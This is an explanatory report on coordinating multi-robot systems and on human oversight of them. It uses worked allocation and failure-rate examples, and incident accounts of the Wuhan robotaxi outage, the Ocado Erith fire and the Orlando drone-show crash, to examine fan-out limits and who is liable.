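# Human Oversight and Liability for Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems

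## What is multi-robot coordination, and where do people come into it?

Multi-robot coordination means planning or adjusting robots' actions in relation to one another. A multi-robot system is a group of two or more robots coordinated in this way, from a pair of machines carrying a car dashboard to thousands of wheeled units moving shelves in a warehouse. The coordinator is the software that allocates tasks, routes or priorities among the robots. It may run on a single server, or each robot may run a copy and exchange messages with the others.

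Companies and researchers group robots because one robot has a finite sensing range, payload and battery, while a group can cover more ground and keep working when a member fails (Yan, Jia and Yang, 2026, *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*). One person can watch a single machine and press its stop button, but with fifty machines the coordinator makes most of the decisions, often faster than anyone could check them. Harm can also follow from a combination of choices that each looked sensible for the individual robot. This leaves open what a human supervisor can still do and who answers for the harm.

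### Fleets, teams and swarms

A fleet is a set of robots that one company runs with shared software and support staff. Robotaxi services are the clearest example. The dispatch software decides which car collects which passenger, so the trips depend on one another. On the road, however, each car drives itself and responds to the fleet's other cars mostly as ordinary traffic. Accident records from such a fleet therefore provide little evidence about robots that work close together on one job.

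A team works on a joint task. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of human-shaped robots that share a network, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) test for joint work by asking whether one robot could still finish its own part if the other were taken away. The two are collaborating if it could not, and only coordinating if it could. In the survey's running example, a car assembly line, two humanoids collaborate to carry a cockpit module too long and heavy for one. Every step that one robot takes pushes on the other through the module, so a late message can make a robot lose its balance. Two humanoids at neighbouring stations only coordinate, which is much easier because they just need to agree on who enters the narrow aisle first.

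A swarm is a large group whose behaviour arises mainly from robots following local rules and reacting to their neighbours. Varadharajan, Soma and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms*, studied one on a mock radiation clean-up, where the robots had to find a target and gather at least ten workers around it. For robots that wander at random, the probability that the target is still undiscovered after time *t* is

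P(X > t) = e^(−2ρsvt)

where ρ is the number of robots per unit of area, *s* the radius within which each can sense the target, and *v* their speed. The average search takes 1/(2ρsv), so doubling the density of robots halves it. A designer can choose these quantities and the local rules, but nobody chooses which robot will find the target.

In the largest simulated arena, a leaderless swarm needed 64 robots to succeed every time, whereas two well-equipped guides leading ten simple workers did the same job with 12. Varadharajan and colleagues also point to the robot groups in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest in exploring tunnels and caves, where human operators oversaw decentralised robots. A working swarm may well have both robot leaders and human supervisors.

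### One allocation problem, solved twice

Most coordination includes the smaller problem of deciding which robot does which task. Suppose three robots must each take one of three tasks, and these are the travel times in minutes.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Robot 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Robot 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

A central planner has access to the whole table. The robots and tasks can be paired in six ways, with totals between 13 and 21 minutes. The planner picks the pairing with the lowest total, in which robot 1 takes B, robot 2 takes A and robot 3 takes C, for 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 minutes. Listing every pairing soon becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Twenty robots and twenty tasks allow more than two quintillion pairings, so planners use shortcuts. The classic one is the Hungarian method, which finds the best pairing without trying them all.

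Now let the robots bid. Clinch, Wood and Manzie (2023), in *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation*, analyse an auction that hands out one task per round to the lowest bidder. A bid is simply a travel cost that the software has calculated. With a limit of one task per robot, the auction runs like this:

1. The lowest figure in the table is 2, so robot 1 wins task A.
2. Robot 2 bids 8 for B and 11 for C. Robot 3 bids 5 and 6. Robot 3 wins B at 5.
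3. Only robot 2 and task C remain, at 11.

The total is 18 minutes, 38% more than the central answer, and the last robot arrives after 11 minutes instead of 6. The extra time comes from the first round. Robot 1 is one minute closer to A than robot 2 is, but robot 1 had a quick alternative in B and robot 2 had none. A bid for one task doesn't reflect a robot's alternatives.

Clinch and colleagues prove that the total travel time under their auction is never more than twice the minimum, but they let a robot win several tasks in a row and assume that a trip takes equally long in both directions and that a detour is never faster than the direct route. Their proof does not cover the one-task rule used here. If robot 2 were poor at stairs and needed 60 minutes to reach C, the central total would stay at 13 minutes while the auction's would rise to 67.

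Clinch and colleagues focus mainly on a different weakness, which is how much a cost can change before the auction assigns the jobs differently. In the example, the margin is narrow. If a parked trolley lengthens robot 1's trip to A from 2 minutes to 3.5, robot 2 wins A, robot 1 takes B and robot 3 takes C. This one small delay changes all three robots' jobs, though the total happens to fall to 13.

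Decentralised coordination need not give worse answers than central coordination. *A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment* (2018) redesigns the central method so that robots can run it among themselves, each exchanging information only with its neighbours. However, the quality of the result can depend on whether the robots have the same information. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) proves that its bidding scheme reproduces a central step-by-step allocation under three conditions: every robot still bidding has the same list of earlier awards, every robot calculates its bids from that list, and the group settles exactly one best bid at a time. A lost message can break the first condition. Other schemes tolerate disagreement but offer a weaker guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues describe a widely used example,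 the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which avoids assigning the same task twice even when robots have different information about their surroundings. It guarantees at least half of the best possible reward if the robots value tasks accurately and extra tasks bring diminishing returns.

In exchange, the group depends less on any one link or server. In one study from the same survey, a simulated humanoid football team reassigned roles in 2.3 seconds with a decentralised method, compared with 5.1 seconds under central coordination. It also kept up its performance with more than half of its messages lost.

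### What language models add

The travel-time table depends on a list of tasks that somebody has already written down. In a disaster or a household, nobody has written one, so recent work uses large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to turn an instruction in ordinary language into subtasks. Older software then does much of the remaining work.

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of coordination between a language model and other software. In a simulated city district with a spreading fire, ground robots and drones must find people and escort them to safety. The language model receives the mission, a description of each robot and a summary of the current map. It returns a list of subtasks ("inspect this region", "escort these people") with the order in which they must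 happen, and it chooses how many robots to hand over to a separate search routine that runs without further instructions. A checking program then rejects any subtask that names a region missing from the map, requires an action no robot can perform, or depends on its own completion. An optimiser assigns the subtasks that are ready to start to ground robots to minimise total time, which is the three-robot problem on a larger scale.

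Over five simulated runs, this arrangement rescued 98% of the civilians, against 89% for the better of two earlier designs that Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt for comparison. The weaker design rescued 32.5%, because its language model repeatedly treated further searching as unnecessary once the robots had observed every region, although new people kept appearing. A checker that tests whether each subtask is possible cannot detect this error, because every instruction in the plan can be valid even when an important one is missing. The new design reduces the problem by listing how old each observation is.

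*Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement with physical robots. Two wheeled robots, a four-legged one and a drone worked outdoors on missions as loosely specified as surveying for damage after a storm. If the language model's plan included inspecting an object that no robot could reach, the checker reported this and the model tried again. The team completed 87.5% of its real-world missions. That is a good result for research but would be a poor one for a service near the public, where staff would have to deal with one failed mission in eight.

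Robot teams still have difficulty with vague instructions. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) tested layers of language models on 70 simulated household tasks for two to four robots. The models split up the work and wrote each part as a formal problem, and a conventional planning program searched for the sequence of actions. Success was 95% on tasks with a few independent parts, 84% on long tasks whose parts depended on one another, and 60% when the instruction left out key details. In one example, the robots had to put a tomato in the fridge. The first plan failed because no robot had opened the door. The second plan sent another robot to open it, but that robot then stood in the way, and only the third plan told it to move aside.

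The method took an average of 173 seconds per task using GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models may be quicker, but even two seconds is too long to wait for a decision about an imminent collision. Nguyen and colleagues find the same solution across the field, in which a slow process proposes plans for the whole group and a fast one on or near each robot checks and executes them. One humanoid system in their survey runs its vision-and-language component 10 times a second and its movement component 120 times a second. Yan and colleagues likewise keep motion, contact and safety checks on the individual robot, even in a design meant to pool as much knowledge as possible.

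### In, on and out of the loop

People can be in, on or out of the loop when a robot makes a decision. A person *in the loop* must approve an action before it happens. A person *on the loop* can watch and intervene, but the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody takes part in the action as it happens, although people designed the system and set its limits beforehand.

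It is tempting to give a whole system one of these labels, and usually wrong. The assembly line that Nguyen and colleagues describe has a fleet manager (a coordinator, in software) on a local server, a line worker at one station, and a remote supervisor who looks after several stretches of the line. A reasonable way to fill in the positions is this:

| Level | Example | Position of people |
|---|---|---|
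| Goals and exceptions | Departing from the current assembly plan | In the loop: the supervisor approves the change first |
| Task allocation | Choosing which humanoid fits the trim clips | On the loop: the coordinator assigns, and the worker can reassign by voice |
| Collision avoidance | Slowing down or stepping aside | Out of the loop: each robot reacts by itself |

Whether robots or people make a decision depends on how much time there is to make it. Two robots that are two metres apart and approaching each other at one metre per second each will meet in one second, which leaves little time for a person to intervene. A change to the assembly plan is less urgent, so there is time to phone a person for a decision.

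A supervisor's position can also change during a single incident. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of steps for recovering from faults. The robot first tries to solve the problem alone, within a fixed time and number of attempts. It then asks another robot for help, then the fleet's coordinator, and finally a human. The supervisor is therefore out of the loop until the easier remedies have failed. Under this design, a robot can ask others for help but can't command them. If robot A needs robot B to open a secured door, B's own rules still determine whether it may, and A gains no authority over a third robot that B calls in.

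*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) draws on 361 requirements gathered from standards, regulations and research papers. It distinguishes supervisory control, in which humans oversee and intervene, from shared decision-making and from independent work with exchange of information. It also treats the day-to-day handover of tasks separately from a human's standing power to override the machine. A company can fully automate the handover and still keep the human override. How useful that override is depends on whether the person holding it has the time and information to use it, and a label such as "human in the loop" does not specify either.

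### The parties

Six parties recur whenever something goes wrong with a robot group.

- The **robot maker** builds the machine and usually the software that controls its movement.
- The **coordinator supplier** provides the software that allocates tasks, routes or priorities. If that software relies on a language model, yet another company may have made the model.
- The **integrator** fits robots, coordinator, network and building together, and decides for instance where the robots may drive and how fast.
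- The **operating company** puts the robots to work and runs them.
- The **supervisor** is the person who watches, directs or answers requests from the robots, often for an employer with its own targets for how many robots each person should handle.
- The **bystander** is anyone near the robots who has no part in running them, such as a pedestrian or a visitor to a warehouse.

One company may fill several of these roles. A robotaxi firm can write the driving software, run the dispatch and employ the supervisors, and buy only the car from someone else. A warehouse may have a different firm in each role, and robots from several makers under one coordinator. The same kind of collision leaves far more contracts and logs to go through in the second case.

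### Where the robots are

Warehouses use the largest numbers of coordinated robots. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that routes the robots through its buildings, and estimated that the model would cut their travel time by 10%. The robots share floors and aisles, so each robot's movements continuously depend on those of the others.

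Robotaxis are fewer and more exposed to the public. In May 2025, Alphabet's Waymo reported about 1,500 cars and more than 250,000 paid trips a week. Remote staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance, though the number of staff per car is disputed. Zipline, a commercial drone delivery company, made its millionth delivery in April 2024. Its aircraft form a fleet, which is very different from the swarms that armed forces are testing. The counts for all three industries are at least a year old and are more useful as milestones than as current totals.

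Humanoid robots are at an early stage of use. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Figure F.02 robot that has operated for more than 1,250 hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Tesla is aiming for a production line with capacity for up to 10 million of its Optimus humanoids, but this target is not evidence that the robots are at work. Much of the research on coordinating humanoids still relies on simulations or other kinds of robot, and only one of the communication studies in the survey directly linked network performance to whether humanoids fell over.

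## What new dangers come from coordinating robots?

A robot working alone can hit someone or stop in a bad place. When many robots share software, floor space and information, one fault can reach all of them at once, and robots that each work correctly can still block or mislead one another.

Some of these dangers have already caused harm. In Wuhan in 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic on the same evening. In Orlando in 2024, a wrong setting sent show drones into one another, and one of them seriously injured a child. At a London warehouse in 2021, a collision between three robots started a fire. Other dangers are known more from analysis and simulation than from accident reports. These include deadlock, conflict between coordinators, unexpected group behaviour and false information from a faulty robot.

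### One fault that stops every robot

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many robots at once. Averages can hide it almost completely. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. The expected number of stops per hour is

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

If the robots stop independently of one another, five or more will stop in the same hour about once every eleven days, and ten or more about once in a thousand years, so a small recovery crew can cope.

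Now suppose that all the robots depend on a server that fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and that every robot stops when it fails. The server adds

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

stops per hour to the average, which rises from 1 to 1.1. A manager reading monthly totals could easily miss the difference. But about every 14 months, all 1,000 robots stop together.

The variance, which measures how far results spread around their average, is more informative. It is about 1 for the independent stops, and the server adds 1,000² × 1/10,000, or about 100. Doubling the company's fleet would double the server's contribution to the average but quadruple its contribution to the variance.

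A good safety record is also weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. At a rate of 0.0001 server failures per hour, the chance of getting through a year (8,760 hours) without one is e^(−0.876), or about 42%. A company that did so would have the same safety record for that year as a company whose robots share no server.

A software update, a faulty map or a batch of bad batteries can affect a whole fleet, just as a server failure can. External events can too. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco stalled Waymo's robotaxis.

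### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so the outage may have stopped about a tenth of them. The cars belonged to one fleet but were not working together as a team.

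Passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because of heavy traffic. One of them spoke to Wang (2026) for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and an evening trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and after about half an hour an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

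Police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure" but did not identify which system had failed or why, and said that the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the authorities would publish their findings, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Nearly four months after the outage, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. By then, regulators had finished an industry-wide safety review and resumed issuing new robotaxi permits. Apollo Go's cars were taking passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan by August, but in early September FintecDaily wrote that the company had still not explained what triggered the failure.

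More specific explanations of the outage are speculation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested either a communication problem or a flaw in the system's algorithms. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the outage, presents the lost connection as fact but cites no official source. The automated voice message in the car fits this theory but is not an investigative finding.

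It is still reasonable to conclude that the cars stopped for a shared reason. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a 1 in 100 chance of stopping in a given hour, ten times the rate in the earlier example, the chance of 100 or more stopping in that hour would be less than 1 in 10^60. The Wuhan incident is therefore strong evidence that common-cause failures happen in real fleets, but much weaker evidence about any particular cause.

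### When robots lose contact

Loss of communication is a danger even when every robot is working perfectly. Engineers have to decide in advance what a robot will do when messages stop arriving. They usually choose to have it enter a minimal risk condition, a state for when the robot cannot safely continue, which in most cases means stopping.

Stopping works well for one slow robot in a warehouse, but less well for a car in a traffic lane, and worse still when 100 cars stop at once. The analysts cited by TechNode thought the Wuhan cars might have made a "safe stop" of this kind, and that its designers might not have allowed for how a mass stop would affect traffic. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. To do that, a car must be able to find a safe place and drive there without help from the server after losing its connection.

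A mass stop also overwhelms the people who are supposed to help. If ten support workers each need ten minutes to deal with a stopped car, a car that stops alone gets help at once, but when 100 stop together, the last passengers wait an hour and a half before anyone starts on their car. This assumes the workers can reach the cars remotely. If the connection has failed, as Zhu suspected, they may have to travel to each one.

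Robots that keep moving after they lose contact may act on old information. If robots are assigned tasks by auction and a message about an earlier award is lost, two robots may set off for the same shelf, each following a plan that is valid given the information it has. In a warehouse this usually wastes a trip, but two drones heading for the same landing pad could collide.

### Deadlock

In a deadlock, robots wait for one another and none can move. For example, four robots might fill a two-by-two block of floor squares, each trying to move clockwise into the next square. If each follows the sensible rule of never entering a square until it is empty, no square ever empties and all four wait forever.

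In this example, each robot's sensors are working and each robot is following its rule, so a monitoring program that looks for faulty robots would find none. Making each robot back away after waiting for ten seconds won't solve the problem if all four started waiting together, because they will back away together, return together and block one another again.

The robot that stood in front of the fridge in Kawabe and Takano's simulation caused a milder version of this problem. In a warehouse, a deadlock usually causes delay, and staff can move a robot to clear it. It becomes a safety problem if the robots block a fire exit, or if they start moving again while someone is among them trying to free them. None of the three accidents in Wuhan, Orlando and London is known to have started with a deadlock.

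### Cascades and the Erith fire

A cascade is a failure that causes further failures. Suppose ten robots share a job and each is working at 90% of its capacity. If one stops, the other nine must work at 100% to keep up. If a second stops, the other eight would need to work at 112.5%, which is impossible. Queues grow, robots miss their charging times, and more of them stop. An operating company that keeps little spare capacity to save money will be close to a cascade most of the time.

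Cascades can also be physical. Ocado, a British online supermarket, uses robots that travel over a large grid to collect groceries. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and a fire started. About 800 staff left the building, according to Fruitnet. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that the fire brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters. A spokesperson quoted by TheBigRedGuide called the fire "very deep-seated", and firefighters were still damping down hot spots well into the next day.

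Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between robots. It says that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, that nobody was hurt and that the site was operating again two days later. It does not explain why the robots collided. The coordinator may have sent them to the same place, a robot may have failed to brake, or something may have been lying on the track. The statement also does not say who was supervising the grid or whether anyone could have intervened.

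This account comes from the company, which published it ten days after the fire, not from an independent investigator. It is good evidence that a collision between closely packed robots can have consequences far beyond three broken machines, but it does not establish that the coordination software made a mistake.

A 2019 fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover is a useful comparison because investigators did publish a cause, and it was unrelated to coordination. According to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, the local fire service and Ocado's insurers concluded that a fault in a battery charging unit had set fire to the plastic lid of one robot, in a building full of goods and other robots. Firefighters took four days to deal with the fire, and about 100 residents had to leave their homes.

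Ocado then removed the plastic lids and added smoke detectors and heat sensors. It credits measures from its 2019 fire safety review with containing the Erith fire. That is plausible, but two fires with different causes are too few to measure how much the changes helped. In both fires, how much burned depended on the building and its fire protection as well as on the robots.

### Sensible rules that combine badly

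A group can also behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying one robot. For example, 40 robots might have a choice of two aisles. Every minute, the coordinator reports how many robots are in each aisle, and each robot takes the one with fewer. If 30 robots start in aisle A and 10 in aisle B, all 40 choose B when the first report arrives. A minute later, they all choose A. The group keeps switching, so one aisle is always jammed while the other is empty.

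The rule would pass any test with a single robot and would probably work with three or four. It causes trouble only when many robots react to the same report at once. More accurate counts would not help, because every count is correct when the coordinator sends it.

Swarm designers use this kind of effect on purpose, as in the radiation clean-up that Varadharajan and colleagues studied. The same method can also produce unwanted results, which a designer may discover only after running the full group in many different situations. Most of what researchers know about this comes from simulations and laboratory tests of robot groups, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

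### Coordinators from different suppliers

A hospital might buy delivery robots from one supplier and cleaning robots from another. Each supplier's coordinator plans routes for its own robots and treats the other supplier's robots as moving obstacles. If the building has one lift, both coordinators may plan to use it at 10 o'clock. The delivery robot waits in front of the doors and the cleaning robot inside can't get out, although both companies' logs would contain a reasonable plan. Neither coordinator can tell the other to move its robot.

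A shared booking system for the lift would solve part of the problem. The hospital would still have to decide whose robot gives way, and what happens if both suppliers label their jobs "urgent".

Qin and colleagues try to settle such questions in advance in their design for robots that ask one another for help. They require a separate permission for overriding another robot's schedule, and they specify which actions the system must record. When two robots' rules have to be combined, the result is "allow", "deny" or "review", where "review" sends an unclear case to a higher level.

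In this design, a human supervisor can withdraw a robot's authority, but the change takes effect only at the next request and does not interrupt an action already in progress. If a robot has begun to lift a heavy load for another robot, withdrawing its authority won't stop the lift, so the supervisor would need a separate stop command.

Qin and colleagues report that their design led to fewer conflicts over authority and fewer broken rules than designs that split each robot into several software agents. They tested this on constructed scenarios, so the result supports the design but does not show how often such conflicts cause accidents in real buildings. The design also relies on a shared register in which robots list what they can do, and competing suppliers would have to agree on such a register before it could help the hospital.

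### When one robot misleads the others

A shared memory lets robots in a group use one another's information, but it can also spread errors among them. Yan and colleagues propose a memory in which robots record what they have observed, so that a new robot doesn't have to explore the whole building again. In their small navigation study, a newly added robot did benefit from the team's combined records.

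In the three-robot auction from the previous section, one false bid can increase the team's total travel time even when the other robots work correctly. Robot 3 needs 6 minutes to reach task A, but suppose a software fault makes it bid 1 minute. It wins A in the first round. Robot 1 then wins B with a bid of 4, and robot 2 has to take C, which is 11 minutes away. The real total is 6 + 4 + 11 = 21 minutes, the worst of the six possible pairings.

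A robot that keeps working but sends believable, wrong information is much harder to find than one that stops, because the delays appear in other robots. In this example, robot 2 arrives last, so a supervisor might start by checking it instead of the faulty robot, even though robot 2 is the only one the fault put at a disadvantage.

Information can also become false without any fault. A robot records that a corridor is clear, and ten minutes later someone parks a bed there. Yan and colleagues list stale information among the unsolved problems of shared memory and want records to include the time of each observation. They also want robots to check one another's records, which works only if the checks are independent. If two robots have copied their information from a third, the memory may contain three matching records that all come from one observation.

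The evidence here is mainly conceptual. Yan and colleagues tested whether shared memory helps a new robot and did not set out to measure how far a faulty robot's errors would spread. An attacker who controlled one robot or the coordinator could deliberately cause many of these failures.

### One wrong instruction and 500 drones

A coordinator can also send a bad plan to robots that are all working properly, and they will carry it out exactly. The mistake can reach every robot in the group within seconds, whereas a mistake in one robot's own planning usually stays with that robot.

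Language models add new ways to make such mistakes. Yan and colleagues describe current language-model planners as brittle because they depend on noisy sensor data, incomplete memory and imperfect estimates of what each robot can do. In Mendoza and colleagues' rescue simulation, for example, the planner stopped searching too early. However, the best-documented accident involved no language model and happened because a person had entered the wrong settings.

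On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements put on a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, with 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each. One person, the remote pilot in command, was legally responsible for the flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a rushed start. About five drones failed to accept their launch data, and the crew did not have all 500 on the network until about five minutes before the show. The crew then restarted the whole group. Afterwards, all but two drones showed green, and the crew removed those two from the show.

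The green lights showed only that the individual drones were ready, not that the plan for the group was correct. The layers of drones rose unevenly, and the drones shifted position as they moved into their first formation. Some collided. According to the preliminary report, the drones had not received the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was misaligned.

The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account of the findings, someone had set the drone show's centre about 5 metres from the correct place. The software therefore gave drones the wrong flight paths, and several paths crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site.

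The direction of the show was also wrong by about 7 degrees, enough to move a drone flying 100 metres from the centre of rotation about 12 metres to the side. WFTV reports that the errors moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

The drones' geofence, a virtual boundary they were not supposed to cross, was also out of date. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The old 5-metre buffer let drones fly farther out before they reached the boundary. Together with the rotation, this left less space between the fence and the audience than the company's rules required.

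FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit a seven-year-old boy flew for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly and then came down, reaching 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when it struck the boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

The pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years. He lost control of 43 drones, almost 9% of the group, and decided to let the others continue. He told investigators that pausing the show and bringing the drones back could have created more hazards, because it would have taken several steps and changed their paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble. He also said that another five or ten minutes and one more run through his checklist might have prevented the accident.

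Sky Elements accepted the findings and said its staff had not followed its procedures that night. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a remote pilot's licence for several safety violations at the show. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, and someone other than the person who entered the settings must check them. These checks take place before take-off, when there is still time to find a wrong number. Once the drones were in the air that night, the pilot could see that something had gone wrong, but he had no quick command he trusted to make the situation safer.

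## How many robots can one person supervise?

One pilot was responsible for all 500 drones in the Orlando show, which was possible only because none was supposed to need his help during it. One person can supervise fewer robots when they occasionally need help. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise at a required level of performance.

### The fan-out formula

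The usual formula, which Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, set out in a review of earlier work, combines two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a set minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. Then

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

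Suppose each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. After helping robot 1, the supervisor can help 600/30 = 20 other robots before robot 1 needs help again, which makes 21 robots in total.

The result depends on the minimum as well as the robots. If the operating company lets each robot stand idle for another five minutes before anyone attends to it, neglect time rises to 15 minutes and fan-out to 31, although neither the robots nor the supervisor has improved.

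The formula also treats the robots as independent. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. The supervisor has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight, so helping one robot creates work with the other. Robotaxis on separate trips are nearly independent, while two humanoids carrying a car's cockpit module are more like the robots pushing the box.

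Earlier studies in the same review found that one person could handle eight to twelve robots at a time, but only a few drones if the drones could not plan their own routes and avoid obstacles. To go far beyond these numbers, designers let the supervisor command many robots at once. If a single 30-second command serves 20 robots, the average interaction time is 1.5 seconds per robot, and with the same neglect time the formula gives 401 robots. This works as long as the robots can all use the same command. A robot that needs individual help, such as one stuck in a ditch, still takes the full 30 seconds and possibly much longer.

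### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach outdoors in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. Two industry-led teams each built a group of small drones and wheeled robots to search mock towns on army training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the people commanding one of these groups at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

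Both teams called their groups swarms, but central software assigned most of the work in the one that Adams and colleagues studied. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town and could not see the real robots. To have a building searched, the commander chose a ready-made tactic and pointed at the building. The software then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could call for a replacement and fly home. The team planned the main phases of a mission in advance, and the commander only had to release each part of the plan.

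Adams and colleagues collected data during 12 shifts. Two people, who had both helped to develop the system, took turns as commander. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. A program used these data to estimate the commander's overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

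Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The overload share was about 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. The commanders mostly rated their workload lower than the program's estimates. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, Adams stresses that the overload came in spikes of three to five minutes and was never sustained. Sustained overload would have tired the commanders and made them less able to run the group safely.

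The timing of the overload is more informative than the average. On 16 November, official visitors came to watch, and the team wanted as many robots as possible moving at once. In those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. The longest period of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when almost nothing was flying. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was restarting software and trying to issue orders that did not get through.

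Later in that shift the network came back, and the team launched its drones in the strongest gusts it had faced on any shift. Some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving their positions, and the commander could not start ordering them home for several minutes. Even with a low workload score, the commander would have had no working means of control at that moment.

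The other commander described a similar problem in an interview after the exercise. The display sometimes lagged behind the real robots by half a minute or more, and the team kept assigning tasks anyway. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The commander felt closest to the limit when the coordinator could not be trusted to choose the robots, because it sometimes mixed real drones with simulated ones. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby, so the commander had to pick out drones one at a time, which brought interaction time back to that of a single robot.

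### How far the result reaches

The OFFSET study is the best field evidence on the question, but it supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, so they were the most experienced users available. Rain forced four of the 12 shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. Most of the outdoor shifts also added simulated robots to the real ones. On 16 November, for example, the commander had 91 real robots, used 74 of them during the visit, and reached a total of 103 different vehicles only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The largest group, with 140 real and 50 simulated robots, had two commanders.

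The workload estimates are also uncertain, so the true share of time in overload could be above or below 3%. Watching was a large part of the job, but the team could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset. It instead used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, and the real visual workload may have been higher. However, Adams and colleagues think stress made physical workload look higher than it was by raising heart rate and breathing.

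The study also made no comparison with smaller groups, so it cannot show where performance begins to fall. In the interview, Adams calls it a first step that depends on the robots recovering from most problems themselves and needing the person less than once every ten minutes.

In the team that Adams and colleagues studied, the "single human" also had a good deal of help. The commander could concentrate on the mission because other people swapped batteries, watched for danger in the field and looked after the coordinator. When the simulated enemy had "neutralised" enough drones, someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived them.

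Taranta and colleagues, who built the other OFFSET group, are more explicit about this. They report that one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They also describe five roles in the human team:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives and changes the plan, but does not direct the robots |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into commands and reports what the robots find |
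| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and repairs faults from a distance |
| Field operations officer | Runs launch, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support | Recovers the robots and prepares them for the next flight |

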